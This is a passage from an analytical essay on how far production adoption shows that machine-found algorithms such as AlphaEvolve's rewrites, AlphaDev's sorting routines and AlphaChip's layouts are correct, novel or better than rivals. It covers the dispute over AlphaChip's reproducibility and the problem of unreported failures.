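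Novikov and colleagues write that a proposal had to pass "robust verification methods" but don't name them. The team probably used equivalence checking, the usual choice for this kind of rewrite. Nobody outside Google can confirm this, but a faulty multiplier in a new generation of chips would be very expensive, so the designers had good reason to be thorough.

#### What a proof of equivalence leaves open

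A redesigned circuit can be equivalent to the old one but take up more area, use more power, or be too slow to finish within one tick of the chip's clock. Design tools estimate all three before manufacture, and engineers can measure power and speed on the finished chip. Power depends on the workload, because a wire uses most of its energy when its value changes. A bit that always stayed at zero used little energy, so removing it may save more area than power.

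Google has published no figure for either saving. Novikov and colleagues report that the synthesis tools found the same improvement independently. If those tools would have removed the bits anyway, the finished chip may be no smaller or cheaper because of AlphaEvolve, though the designers got a cleaner description earlier. Adoption is then strong evidence that the rewrite is correct, because the designers could not risk a mistake, but almost no evidence that it saved anything.

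In Novikov and colleagues' May 2026 review of AlphaEvolve's uses, Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon of the next generation of TPUs. This may be the same rewrite or a later one. If it is the same, "counterintuitive" is a surprising description, because standard tools also made the change.

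### Databases and compilers in 2026

According to the same review, write amplification in Google's Spanner database fell by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data written to storage divided by the amount users asked to write. Spanner puts new data in new sorted files and regularly merges files in a process called compaction, which copies old data again. If write amplification fell from 10 to 8, for example, the storage devices would write a fifth less data for the same requests.

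AlphaEvolve refined the heuristics for compaction, so, as with Borg, a poor choice should waste resources but not corrupt data. Compacting less often can reduce write amplification, but it usually makes reads check more files and leaves outdated copies taking up space for longer. The review gives no figures for read speed or storage space.

It also credits AlphaEvolve with insights for compiler strategies that made software nearly 9% smaller. Novikov and colleagues don't name the experiment, but it is probably one reported in *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite a compiler's decision rules. One of these rules controls inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can make a program larger, but if only one place calls the function, the compiler can delete the original and the program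 shrinks. The compiler checks that each replacement is legal before it consults the rule, so a bad rule can't make the compiled program incorrect.

Across more than ten of Google's production programs, the new rule reduced program size by an average of 8.79% compared with LLVM's standard rule. But Google was already using a neural network instead of the standard rule, and the network reduced size by 8.52%. The new rule made programs only about 0.3% smaller than the network did. If this is the source of "nearly 9%", most of that reduction was available before AlphaEvolve.

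The new rule may still be the better choice. It has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, and unlike a neural network it needs no special machinery inside the compiler. It also kept its advantage across four monthly snapshots of Google's code. Chen and colleagues don't report that it has replaced the network.

Some of the reported searches went less well. When inlining was scored on speed and the search started from a rule that never inlined anything, the best result after 60 rounds was still 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule. A newer Gemini model starting from the same point also failed to beat LLVM's rule in 100 rounds, which took about a week. It got ahead, by 0.61%, only when it started from the earlier model's best attempt. These results show adopters how much effort a small gain in a mature compiler can take.

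#### AI-Propeller

A large program's instructions don't all fit in the processor's fast memory, so the processor often has to wait for them. Google's Propeller tool reduces the waiting by reordering blocks of code within each function and moving rarely used blocks out of the way. *AI-PROPELLER* (Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to extend this across functions, so a block can sit next to code from a different function that runs just before or after it. In the Clang compiler, two functions that often run together were 24 megabytes apart in the original program. Propeller brought them within 25 kilobytes of each other, and the new layout brought them within 0.2 kilobytes.

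The search took 2.7 days and timed the candidates on real processors. Ordinary timing noise would have hidden the small gains, so the team fixed the clock speed, switched off other features that make timings vary, and ran each candidate ten times. This reduced the variation between runs to 0.02–0.04%.

With the new block order, Clang ran 1.6% faster than with the best existing method for reordering blocks within functions. When the team forced all the blocks back into their own functions but kept their new order, the gain fell to about 0.3%, so roughly four-fifths of it came from mixing code across functions. Few of the other published results separate the effect of the new idea from the effects of the rest of the change.

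The settings that worked for Clang made no difference on Google Search. The team tuned a separate set for Search and gained 0.23% over the layout already in production. It tuned and evaluated these settings on Search's own test workload and doesn't mention checking them on another. A gain of 0.23% would be worth a lot on a service that size, but the team doesn't report that the new layout has replaced the one in production.

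### Customers' results and outside checks

Since Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, much of the new evidence has come from customers. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote some who compare the new code with what they were already using. FM Logistic improved warehouse routes by 10.4% over a version it had already optimised, and saves more than 15,000 kilometres of staff travel a year. If both figures describe the same routes, staff previously travelled about 144,000 kilometres a year, which sounds more like one warehouse than the whole company. Coolblue, an online retailer, reduced the error of its production sales forecast by more than 5% after 200 rounds of search. Klarna doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines.

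Other results, like those of Kinaxis, are at an earlier stage. The chip maker Infineon mentions only initial experiments, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory calls its work on a supercomputer an encouraging first step. Reported figures can also differ between sources. In May, Google credited the advertising company WPP with accuracy gains of 10%, but in July WPP itself reported gains of 5–10%, depending on the use.

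InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* points out that the announcement includes no independent benchmarks. Customers who gained nothing from the system also have little reason to appear in it. A year earlier, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found the production gains Google reported impressive but wrote in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that he couldn't evaluate them in depth, because Google had given too little information and he wasn't an expert in those areas. He also asked the team to publish how much human time and computing its results had taken, including the unsuccessful attempts.

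The table shows how far each result had got when its developers reported it, and what somebody outside could test.

| Result | Reported figure | Stage | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini tiling heuristic | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | In production | Nothing, since the heuristic is private |
| FlashAttention | Kernel 32% faster | Test on one configuration | Nothing |
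| TPU circuit | None for area or power | Part of a new TPU | Nothing |
| Spanner compaction | Write amplification down 20% | Apparently in production | Nothing |
| Inlining rule | Programs 8.79% smaller than with LLVM's rule | Test on production programs | The published rule, on other programs |
| AI-Propeller on Clang | 1.6% faster | Test | Much of it, since Clang is public |
| AI-Propeller on Google Search | 0.23% faster | Test | Nothing |
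| Encryption kernels | Bootstrap 2.5 times as fast | Test on real TPUs | The code, on a rented TPU |
| FM Logistic | Routes 10.4% better | Apparently in use | Nothing |
| Kinaxis | Forecast accuracy up more than 22% | Early testing | Nothing |

Nobody outside the companies and their partners seems to have published a re-run of any of these. The encryption kernels would be the easiest to re-run, because the three main changes are in public pull requests and Google Cloud rents out the type of chip the team timed them on.

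## Whether adoption shows that an algorithm is new or better than its rivals

Engineers who adopt an algorithm compare it with the code they already run. Suppose a company's current routine takes 100 milliseconds, a candidate takes 95, and a method nobody at the company has tried would take 80. Switching to the candidate still saves 5 milliseconds, so the engineers can make a good decision without knowing about the faster method, and they can switch again if someone proposes it. They also have no reason to care who thought of the candidate first. A well-known method may even be safer, because other programmers already know how to maintain it.

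Adoption is almost no evidence of novelty, and it is evidence of superiority only over the replaced code, which may have been a weak rival. For example, Mankowitz and colleagues point out that the small sorts AlphaDev's patch replaced in libc++ had not changed in over a decade.

### How new AlphaDev's routines were

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that AlphaDev had discovered "hitherto unknown routines". But removing the jumps, probably the change that mattered most for speed, was not new. In 2015, Codish and colleagues built small sorts from branchless sorting networks, used them inside quicksort, and measured significant real-world gains.

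AlphaDev's swap move has a better claim to be new. In the blog post *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023), who wrote a C library, showed that the move saves one copy instruction, which can be deleted without affecting the result. She treated the find as new and wasn't surprised that programmers could have missed it for decades. The instruction looks necessary, and it takes some reasoning to see that it isn't.

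The saving also depends on the processor. On x86, a conditional move overwrites one of its inputs, so a program often has to copy a value before comparing and swapping. ARM's equivalent instruction writes its result to a separate register. Justine's ARM version of the AlphaDev sort has 13 instructions, excluding the return. An ordinary three-element network also has 13, with two to load the numbers, three for each of the three compare-and-swap steps, and two to store the results. The trick therefore saves no instructions on ARM, and any gain there must come from elsewhere, such as removing the jumps.

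Even on x86, deleting the instruction saves little. Ullrich and Hack explain that a modern processor handles such a copy by relabelling its registers, without using an arithmetic unit, though the instruction still takes up memory and decoding capacity. This may be why nobody had looked very hard for the saving.

#### The claim that 17 instructions is the minimum

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved that no program for sorting three elements has fewer than 17 instructions. Their brute-force search covered roughly 10^32 programs and took more than three days. Cassio Neri's *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* gave two counterexamples in July 2023.

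His 14-instruction program contains a loop, which makes it shorter but not necessarily faster. It executes 10 instructions if the third number is already the largest, and 20 in the other four of the six possible orders. His 15-instruction program has no jumps, but it uses a small lookup table and arithmetic instructions that AlphaDev's search did not include.

Ullrich and Hack later confirmed the minimum for programs that use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves. The original claim was therefore right for AlphaDev's instruction set but wrong as Mankowitz and colleagues had worded it. This didn't affect libc++ users, who don't run AlphaDev's assembly.

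Neri also wrote an ordinary C version of the three-element sort. In his tests on two processors with two compilers, AlphaDev's program took 7% to 29% longer than his, even though his compiled to more instructions (18). He did not claim that his version was original and thought somebody had very likely written it before.

#### How easily others found the same thing

AlphaDev took about 6 minutes to find a three-element sort using Google's TPU chips. Ullrich and Hack's search found one in 97 milliseconds on what they call a standard notebook. For five elements, AlphaDev took about 17 hours and Ullrich and Hack's search took about 11 minutes. A random search by the AlphaDev team, starting from a near-optimal sort, took 0.4 seconds for three elements.

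These times make the discovery look easier than it was. Ullrich and Hack already knew that a program shorter than the textbook network existed, and they designed their search rules specifically for sorting. The random search needed a good program to start from, which AlphaDev did not. But a library's maintainers only need the finished routine, and an established search method could probably have produced a similar one without a learning system.

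### Thousands of equally short programs

Ullrich and Hack listed all of the shortest programs for sorting three elements. They found 5,602, each with 11 instructions, which is the length of AlphaDev's 17-instruction program without the six instructions that load and store the numbers. Many differ only in the order of their instructions or the choice of registers, and together they use only 23 different combinations of instructions.

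Researchers found more than 2.2 million programs that sort four elements in 20 instructions, not counting loads and stores. That search discarded some possibilities to save time, so the true number may be higher. A separate two-week search found no program with 19. The textbook sorting network also has 20, so AlphaDev could not have found a shorter program using these instructions.

The count of 5,602 programs for three elements could be too high, because some of them could fail on ties. Ullrich and Hack argued that testing each program on the six orders of three different numbers was enough. Testing the programs on the seven patterns with ties would settle the question.

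Ullrich and Hack, who presented the work at a compiler conference in March 2025, also timed the programs in isolation and inside two complete sorts. The table shows some of their results in milliseconds.

| Three-element routine | On its own | Inside quicksort | Inside mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest of the 5,602 | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Neri's fastest program in each test | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
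| Ordinary C++ using the standard swap function | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |
| C++ with three conditional swaps | 27.7 | 829 | 1,362 |
| Slowest of the 5,602 | 10.9 | 982 | 1,595 |

When the shortest programs were run on their own, the slowest took 88% longer than the fastest, so programs of the same length can differ widely in speed. AlphaDev's program ranked 1,494th out of roughly 5,600, better than most but not exceptional. An ordinary C++ function was as fast as AlphaDev's program on its own and inside quicksort, but slightly slower inside mergesort.

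The version with conditional swaps took four times as long as AlphaDev's program when run on its own, but only 5% longer when used inside quicksort. Replacing it with almost any of the other programs would have helped, so a gain after adopting AlphaDev's program couldn't have shown that it was the best choice.

The order of the leading programs is less certain. All the timings come from one type of processor, and Ullrich and Hack picked the fastest program separately for each test, which favours programs that happened to run fast in that test. Judging by the instruction counts, Neri's entry is his C version when timed on its own and his 15-instruction program inside both complete sorts. Ullrich and Hack's results also disagree with Neri's on whether his C version is faster than AlphaDev's program when each is timed on its own. Changing the instructions mattered more than either difference.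 An ordinary network built from minimum and maximum instructions took 5.3 milliseconds, less than the fastest of the 5,602.

### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Google's chip-placement method, later named AlphaChip, produces layouts rather than programs, but its developers have relied on production use as evidence much more heavily than AlphaDev's did. The method places a chip's macros, large components such as memory blocks. Their positions affect the chip's total wire length, speed and power use.

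AlphaChip places macros one at a time, and a neural network learns from the score of each finished layout. In *Nature* in June 2021, its developers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on power, performance and area. They also reported better results than the academic placement tool RePlAce and simulated annealing. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and accepts some that make it worse, but fewer as the search goes on.

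The score that guides AlphaChip, called the proxy cost, is

cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion,

where density measures how tightly the parts are packed and congestion measures how crowded the wiring is. Calculating it is much quicker than completing the design and measuring the result.

#### The critics' case

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues first tested the method in 2023 and extended the study in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They argue that outsiders still can't reproduce the *Nature* results because, as of November 2025, Google had not fully released the data or the code. Two important parts, including the proxy cost calculation, are available only as a compiled program.

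Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, made broader accusations in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. He combined the 2023 study with an unpublished internal Google study claiming that well-implemented annealing beat AlphaChip. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), he alleged irreproducible research, cherry-picking and probable leakage of test data into training. He also suggested that Google might be using inferior AlphaChip layouts in its own chips to support the paper.

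#### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues, who developed AlphaChip, replied that the 2023 study hadn't run their method as published. AlphaChip is supposed to improve with experience, and they had trained it on 20 other chip blocks before testing it. The 2023 study skipped this pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game. On one public processor design, AlphaChip without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results that the pre-trained version achieved in 6.

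They also denied misconduct. They said a Google committee had refused to publish the internal critique because its data didn't support its conclusions, and that Markov hadn't disclosed that he was one of its authors. They also said he worked for Synopsys, which licenses competing tools. Kahng, the senior author of the 2023 study, was also senior author of RePlAce, a rival method. All the main participants therefore had some stake in the outcome.

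*Nature* added an editor's note to the AlphaChip paper in September 2023 and began a second round of peer review. Goldie and colleagues report that the journal finished in April 2024, found "little that actually needs correcting", and published an addendum that September. Google also released a pre-trained version of the model in 2024. The journal's decision is good evidence against the accusation of fraud but weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats other tools, because reviewers don't normally re-run a method on their own chip designs.

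#### The revised tests

Cheng and colleagues changed their experiments to address most of the objections.

| Objection | First study | Revised study |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | None | Google's released model, and the team's own pre-training |
| Too little computing | 26 processes collecting experience | 256 processes, against 512 in *Nature* |
| Training stopped early | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds, repeated if training failed |
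| Old chip technology | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7-nanometre designs added |

They still used 8 graphics processors instead of the 16 in *Nature*, but cited Google's guidance that 8 were enough. On the one 7-nanometre design that Google has published, their pre-trained run reached a proxy cost of 0.761, where lower is better. Google's reference result was 0.787, so they were probably running the method correctly. Annealing reached 0.750.

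The main comparison covered three designs in three chip technologies. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and a commercial placer from Cadence needed the least wire in eight. On the two larger designs, human experts beat the pre-trained AlphaChip in five of six cases. AlphaChip's best results against annealing were on timing, which measures how late signals arrive. Cheng and colleagues credit it with six wins out of nine, though the values they list support at most five.

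AlphaChip also took a lot of computation to run. The team estimated that, for one of the larger designs, it used the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than 3 for the Cadence tool.

Goldie and colleagues objected that a commercial tool released years after their paper might have built on their work. In response, Cheng and colleagues tested the 2019 version of Cadence's placer, which predates the first AlphaChip preprint. On a small 7-nanometre design, Cadence's placer needed 13% less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip, but AlphaChip's timing was better.

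They also tested whether the proxy cost predicts the quality of the finished chip. Across 30 good AlphaChip layouts, the proxy cost had a rank correlation of 0.40 with final wire length but only 0.09 with total lateness, where 1 means that two measures order the layouts identically and values near 0 mean that they are unrelated. Goldie and colleagues had called the earlier version of this test flawed. If the new result is right, the layouts with the best scores often won't produce the best chips, so engineers need to check several with full design tools.

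The two sides now agree at least that AlphaChip gains little from starting positions supplied by a commercial tool. The 2023 study had suggested otherwise, but Goldie and colleagues removed that information and saw no loss of quality, and the revised study also found little effect.

The revised tests don't show how well AlphaChip works inside Google. They used an academic 7-nanometre design kit with generated memory blocks, while Google designs successive generations of similar chips and can train on its own earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues also left out a newer version that combines the method with another placement technique, because they wanted to test the original claims. AlphaChip could be useful to Google and still be a poor choice for a company without a large collection of similar designs.

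### What the production chips can settle

Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in Trillium, and that the share of each chip's blocks laid out by AlphaChip rose every time. Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in its Axion server processors. MediaTek, an outside chip maker, said it had extended the method for its own chips.

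Google's use of AlphaChip layouts in its TPUs is strong evidence that the method works in Google's design process. A manufactured layout has passed the company's checks, and designers who keep choosing a tool for new chips presumably find it useful. Markov's suggestion that Google knowingly used inferior layouts is hard to believe, because a worse TPU would cost the company far more than a discredited paper would. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the team's own measurements.

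The deployments are much weaker evidence on the other disputed claims. Google's designers may have compared AlphaChip's layouts with human ones and used AlphaChip's where they were better. But that wouldn't show an outsider whether annealing or a commercial placer, given the same time and computing, would have done better on those blocks. The deployments also don't show whether the *Nature* experiments were fair or whether others could repeat them.

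Goldie and colleagues describe a blind internal study at Google from May 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won 15, lost 1 and tied 4. If AlphaChip and the first tool were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur only about 2.5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the blocks were Google's own, and Goldie and colleagues did not publish the tools' names or the layouts, so outsiders can't check whether Google's engineers gave each tool suitable settings.

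A fair comparison would give every tool the same blocks, computing power and tuning effort, and measure the finished designs. Cheng and colleagues' comparison comes closer to this than any production record does, but it uses designs that are less like Google's.

### What companies announce and what they leave out

Companies gain from announcing that they use their own discoveries. Google rents out TPUs and sells access to AlphaEvolve, and news of a successful deployment helps sell both. It also helps with recruitment and gives the researchers credit for work that reached real users. Companies may also want legal protection, and thirteen of the AlphaDev authors disclosed that they were planning a patent application. A patent examiner has to search for earlier versions of an idea, which LLVM's reviewers did not have to do.

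Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep the supporting data private. Goldie and colleagues say that standard licences for commercial placers forbid publishing comparisons, and that they had to comply with export controls before releasing their code. They also say that AlphaChip is in other Google hardware they can't yet disclose. Academics face similar limits. Cheng and colleagues got Cadence's permission to publish the scripts for its tools, but had to rescale some results to protect a chip manufacturer's confidential data.

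These restrictions would matter less if companies also reported failures. No public record lists the machine-found algorithms that companies tried in production and then withdrew. Some of this history is visible in open-source projects. LLVM, for example, temporarily reversed its sorting clean-up in 2024. Engineers who remove a disappointing change inside a company have little reason to write about it. Similarly, Google has not published how often its designers tried AlphaChip on a block and chose another layout.

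An announced success is harder to judge when failures go unreported. Suppose a company tests 200 machine-found algorithms in production, and its test detects 80% of real improvements but also passes 2.5% of useless algorithms. If 20 of the 200 are real improvements, the company adopts about 16 of them and 4 or 5 useless ones, so about 22% of its adopted algorithms do nothing. If 100 are real improvements, it adopts about 80 of them and 2 or 3 useless ones, so only about 3% do nothing, but the announcements would look the same.

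The number of failed attempts also matters to anyone thinking of using the same method. Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip could succeed in one run and fail in the next with the same design, settings and machine. On a design four times the size of Google's public one, training from scratch failed in all three attempts. A company can repeat a failed run and use the layout that works, but customers and competitors who see only the finished chip can't estimate how many runs failed.

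The AlphaEvolve team would fill part of this gap by publishing its unsuccessful attempts, as Davis requested. Companies could also report how many algorithms they tested in production, how many they kept and how many they later removed. They could publish these counts without revealing a chip design or the size of a data centre.
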